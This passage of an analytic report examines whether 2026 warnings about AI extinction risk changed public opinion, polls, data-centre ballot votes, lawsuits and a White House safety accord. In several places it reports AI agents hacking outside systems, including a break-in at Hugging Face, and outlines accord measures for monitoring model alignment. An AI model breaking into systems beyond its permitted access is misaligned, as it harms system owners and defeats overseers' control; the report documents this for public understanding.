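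But attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several striking new arguments might well decide they had known little before, which would produce part of the pattern. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could also make people more confident than they should be.

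The survey had no control group, and one of the two authors was the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title and was unusually worried before it began. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The survey is decent evidence that a long discussion can change the minds of interested newcomers, but it provides little evidence about people who would never go to such a talk.

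### Company heads, scientists and a real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

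For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had looked like conjecture in July had become reality.

This is a useful clue, but Engagious gives no scores or sample size. Between the rounds, it also cut the script's claim that AI makes people dumber and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. A firmer test would randomly assign people to hear either the three company heads or the break-in and keep the rest of the script the same.

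One experiment did vary the messenger this way, though on another subject. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to +100, bad news lowered people's opinion of that effect by 28 points when it came from the scientist and 30 when it came from the journalist. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, preference for a fridge with AI.

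These results are compatible, because people could reasonably ignore small differences between messengers and still discount someone with a large stake. Neither a scientist nor a journalist obviously gains from saying that AI uses a lot of electricity, whereas Musk, Altman and Amodei sell AI, and about three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. But none of these studies compares the same extinction warning from a company head and an independent scientist, so the advice to choose independent messengers is based mostly on common sense.

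Another popular technique is to tell people that many experts agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI. The technique would be hard to use for warnings of extinction, because experts disagree widely about the size of the danger.

### Why might extinction be a hard message to sell?

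Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns should start with jobs and children rather than extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a communications group that wants the public to demand AI regulation. They take existential risk seriously, so they have no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail.

One of three proposed psychological barriers is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the reminder and hold more tightly to what they already believe.

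People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's time horizon rises from 10 to 20 hours in four months. Someone who expects another 10 hours every four months will predict 80 hours two years later. If the horizon keeps doubling instead, it will reach 1,280 hours. A scenario like *AI 2027* seems absurdly fast to someone who expects linear growth.

The last barrier is that people remember and engage with information better when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Risks to jobs or children are easier to relate to, because almost everyone has had a job or known a child.

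In October 2025 the group tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the ones in each set that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

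This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them work. The ranking could look the same if all 18 messages were powerful or all were useless. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single line about AI as a therapist lowered the mental health score, and a badly written line about extinction could have lowered that theme's score too.

The test can't show why the extinction messages lost, either. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that the three barriers apply to AI. The evidence for the first is especially weak. In their own search data, news of suicides linked to chatbots attracted far more interest than AI extinction did. If people avoided the subject of death, they should have avoided those stories too. The third barrier explains both results on its own, because a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

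The warnings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also raised concern about existential harm, which would be unlikely if people generally rejected such messages. Avoidance might still matter outside experiments, where people can scroll past headlines they don't want to read.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* offers a simpler explanation. It examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, mentioned by 36%, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. People don't always know their own motives, but those who put climate change first aren't obviously avoiding frightening subjects.

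### From belief to policy and action

To get a law passed, a campaign has to worry readers, persuade them to support the law, and get some of them to act, such as by voting or writing to a politician. Brodeur and colleagues measured all three, although for action they relied on what people said they would do.

Bad news about AI and the environment lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points. It raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points, on a scale of the same length. People said they would use AI less, but the news had no clear effect on whether they preferred an AI thermostat to a traditional one. The effect became weaker, or at least less consistent, as the questions moved from beliefs to specific decisions.

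Messages about the speed of AI progress also seem to have limited effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Menon and Zhang. Adults who read about the rapid development of language models expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences and economic outlook hardly changed. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". This is one of the more discouraging results for researchers whose main message is that capabilities are growing too fast, because making a danger seem closer isn't enough if people don't know what they want the government to do about it.

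Jobs may be the best subject for getting attention but not for getting a law passed. In focus groups by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had more encouraging results. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked people to report their own change of mind, a kind of question that people tend to answer with yes, and they may have done so as much out of politeness as because they were persuaded.

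Other evidence suggests that very brief messages have little effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, gave people a single hopeful or gloomy sentence. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the gloomy one, and pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Longer texts and an hour's discussion had clearer effects, but they were tested on different audiences with different questions. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to give similar people long and short versions of the same argument.

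They would also need to contact those people again weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi excluded earlier participants from their later experiments, so they could not track anyone's opinions over time. Hou and colleagues asked their second set of questions immediately after the reading, and the Harvard audience answered before going home. A change of opinion that fades within a week could still lead people to sign a petition on their way out, but it would not help much in an election.

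Real action is the least-tested stage. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article reports only the ratings. Even a successful message may lead few people to act. If 100,000 people read a warning, 10% became more worried, a fifth of those came to support a law, and a tenth of those wrote to a politician, the result would be 200 letters. These percentages are invented, but 200 letters could matter to a single legislator, so even a small effect could be useful.

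### Which advice has evidence behind it?

Communicators can warn about extinction with little risk of making readers care less about present harms. This advice has the best evidence, from three large controlled experiments. There is also fairly good evidence that communicators needn't spend much effort adding or removing words that make AI sound human, since readers respond more to what a text says about AI.

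The advice to describe real incidents instead of quoting famous people is promising, but it rests mainly on the Engagious groups. The change from July to August is also relevant to the plan to start with everyday harms and move on to catastrophe, because the July script was already meant to win people's trust through their current concerns, and it still did not persuade conservatives that a catastrophe was plausible. If Engagious is right, messages that start with jobs still need evidence about the larger danger.

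Engagious also found that people supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests, incident reports and a way to switch systems off in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. A campaign for a particular law may therefore not need to convince everyone that AI could kill them, but people who support the law for other reasons may accept a version that does nothing about catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to independent audits and safety tests that also cover frontier models, but they admit that the result could be only age limits.

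The evidence doesn't show that campaigners should avoid mentioning extinction altogether. Extinction came last in a contest between short messages, which is a reason to leave it out of short messages such as posters, but people who heard a fuller argument often took it seriously. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) makes the more moderate recommendation to move away from stories in which harm is inevitable and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. That seems sensible, given that Hou's readers lost confidence in safety testing. Testing this advice would require giving similar groups the same warning with and without a remedy, then checking a month later what they had done.

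## Whether the warnings changed opinion and politics

It is much harder to tell whether a warning changed anyone's mind in ordinary life than in an experiment, because researchers can't decide who reads it and everyone hears the same news at about the same time. One simple check is whether worry rose after the warnings of summer 2026, as it should have if they made the public more worried.

### When opinion changed

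Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. They asked again in September, after the Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

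The whole rise came before the summer. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the true change from March to September was between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A small effect is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

This is fairly good evidence that the summer's warnings did not change what people expect from AI in their own lives. It is much weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, because someone could start to fear that humans will lose control of AI in 2030 and still give the same answer about daily life. Earlier warnings may have contributed to the 11-point rise between the first two polls, since Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the call to prohibit superintelligence and Amodei's January essay all came out in that period.

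Polls show no clear rise in the share of people who say AI is moving too fast, either. In May, 71% said so in a YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% said so in September, in a poll by a different pollster, AP-NORC.

### Worry about extinction

YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI could wipe out humanity, which is the closest thing to a repeated survey question on catastrophe. In November 2023, about 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). About a year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. So concern apparently fell over that year, after the pause letter and the extinction statement had made headlines.

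It has since risen, but only on one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, compares the latest answers with those of 2023:

| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Most of the rise among liberals probably came after late 2024, when the figure for all adults was only 36%. Two readings aren't enough to date it more closely, so it might have happened in 2025, around the July incidents, or in September.

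The split seems to have arisen because people's politics determined whether they heeded the warnings. Since January 2025 a Republican president has championed AI, which gives liberals a reason to distrust it and conservatives a reason to discount the alarm. If hearing the warnings had been enough to persuade people, conservatives' views should have shifted too, especially as right-biased news outlets had mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-biased ones.

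Some evidence does point to a rise in concern in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from September 18–21 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry in the week of the warnings in Britain, where Trump isn't a candidate. These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's if the warnings made AI seem more dangerous in general but didn't change what people expected from it at home or at work.

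### Other reasons for concern to rise

Jobs, electricity bills, personal experience with chatbots, distrust of technology companies and news of incidents could all have made people more negative about AI. The July incidents can't explain a rise that was over by March, but the other possible causes were all present by then. Quinnipiac's two earlier polls help somewhat in narrowing these down, because a factor that stayed the same is a poor explanation for the change in opinion.

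| What Americans said | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| They have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
| They can trust AI's information only sometimes or hardly ever | about the same | 76% |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | about the same | 76% |

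Of the opinions in the table, the expectation of job losses rose most, which suggests that jobs are the most likely cause. Distrust of AI's answers and of companies' openness was already high and barely changed, so chatbots' wrong answers are an unlikely cause, even though many more people were using chatbots. Distrust of companies could still have mattered indirectly, for instance if people who already distrusted them began to notice AI at work.

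Electricity may matter more than these questions suggest. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll from early in the year in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% job losses. Support for a new data centre nearby was 37%, but fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. An extra $5 a month would change few people's views on human extinction, so much of the hostility to AI that politicians hear about is probably hostility to its costs.

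### Why repeated polls can't settle it

All of these causes change at once between any two polls. In September alone, Americans could have heard about Coxon's resignation, read about layoffs and opened a higher electricity bill. The difference between two polls shows only the net effect. If the warnings made Democrats more worried while Trump's dismissal of them made Republicans less worried, the national figure might not change.

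Comparable long-run surveys on AI are also rare, according to Our World in Data, which relies on two YouGov series that appear only twice a year. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports answers to the same questions from February–March and June–July 2026, with about 1,300 adults each time and results split by party and by how much people use AI. The data end before September, but a third round would at least show whether opinion shifted in the same direction among heavy users and non-users.

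A better design would interview the same people every few weeks and record what they had heard. Another would take a survey already under way when Coxon resigned and compare people interviewed just before and just after. Bills and jobs change little within a few days, so a sudden difference would suggest that the news had changed opinion. But the groups would be small, and with 500 people in each, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 points.

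Local causes are easier to isolate, because some places have them and others don't. Researchers could compare the change in worry where electricity prices jumped with the change elsewhere:

effect of prices = change where prices jumped − change elsewhere

Suppose worry about AI rose from 50 to 58% where electricity prices went up and from 50 to 54% where they didn't. Prices would account for 4 points of the rise, provided worry would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. This method doesn't work well for a warning that reaches the whole country, because there is no unexposed group to compare. Researchers are therefore likely to establish how jobs and electricity prices affect opinion before they establish how the warnings do.

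### The data-centre votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Voters' reasons for opposing data centers had little to do with losing control of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use, local control and the rapid spread of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizations had been fighting these projects for years, so their opposition can't have come from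 the warnings of 2026.

Forty out of 41 also overstates national opposition to data centres. A measure usually gets onto a local ballot because residents have organized against a project, so the towns that voted were not typical. National polls disagree. In the Politico poll, 37% would have supported a local data centre and 28% would have opposed one, while Quinnipiac found 65% opposed in March.

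The votes against data centers could still slow capability gains somewhat, because developers need the computing power. But safety campaigners' new allies against these companies have different aims. A voter who wants cheaper electricity, for example, has no reason to object if a company that can't build in one town builds in the next.

### Candidates and campaign money

In Texas, Democrats made data centres a campaign issue in races at every level. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a state tax break for data centres that may cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented leaders who closed schools for lack of money and gave "billions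 to data centers".

That argument is about who gets public money, and it would apply equally to a subsidized car factory. The victories also don't prove that the argument won votes. Democrats led by 12 points nationally in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), and voters said the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most. In the same poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, but few people were likely to choose a candidate for that reason.

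Industry insiders clearly came to see the argument over AI safety as important enough to spend heavily on both sides. Their spending isn't evidence that voters had taken an interest in it, because political committees can advertise on any subject they think will win. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want safeguards.

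The election may matter more for the hearings that could follow it. Stanciuc reports that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, predicted afterwards that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Hearings could give safety researchers a much larger audience, even if anger about electricity helped to bring them about.

### A lawsuit and a leaked bill

The warnings had a more direct influence on a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12. The suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division seeks to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that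 AI could threaten humanity.

This lawsuit relied mainly on safety arguments, and insiders supplied the evidence. The companies are in an awkward position because the consumers who sued in September also quoted the companies' public statements, but to accuse them of agreeing to slow down. However, a handful of organizations can file a lawsuit without public support, and persuading a judge to stop an industry is much harder than filing one.

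Anthropic, itself an AI company, had been lobbying Congress with a confidential draft AI law, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

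Six weeks later, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei asked for government or licensed testers and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Both positions were closer to the critics' than the draft's had been. The essay was not a bill, and the company may have planned some of this anyway, but the order of events suggests that informed critics influenced Anthropic. Most voters had probably never heard of the draft.

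### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories ran or represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies also make sure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
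2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws but has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The unusual name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)).

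*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to Mark Zuckerberg, who opposed a coordinated slowdown. He had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support for it. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

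Safety researchers can claim some credit for the accord's content. Two weeks before he signed it, Trump had dismissed their warnings as "things that won't happen", yet the text covers alignment and models that break into other people's systems. The clause on hacking closely matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures.

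The accord suited people who wanted to keep developing AI, because it does not limit the pace of development. Its four layers include outside evaluators, as Amodei had asked, but do not give them employee-like access. Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

Public opinion may have influenced the accord indirectly. The midterms were five weeks away, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence in the technology. Companies that fear a backlash have reason to promise safeguards even if the public is angrier about electricity than about loss of control. Incidents and pressure from insiders probably explain why the accord exists, and the administration's dislike of regulation explains why it is voluntary.

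### Did the warnings move insiders more than the public?

Officials began to act before the summer's warnings. Trump's June 2 order on access to frontier models came after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Jain found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues at the time, so it is hard to credit the order to public pressure. The model's ability to write exploits and Anthropic's willingness to withhold it explain the order much better.

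Executives went further in the autumn, when two companies brought in outside evaluators and one delayed a training run. Warnings can plausibly have more effect on executives than on voters, because executives see evidence that outsiders don't, and a few of them can change what a company does. A campaign aimed at voters has to persuade millions of people and then wait for an election.

However, the comparison overstates the warnings' effect. An executive's promise makes the news immediately, while a poll averages over everyone, including people who never heard the warnings. Altman and Amodei had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, so they didn't need convincing in 2026 that the danger was worth taking seriously. They had other reasons to act too, such as lawsuits and the prospect of selling shares to the public.

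OpenAI's history suggests that warnings alone were not enough even inside the companies. On the day of the accord, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives had better information than voters and heard the warnings from their own staff, but they slowed frontier development only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.
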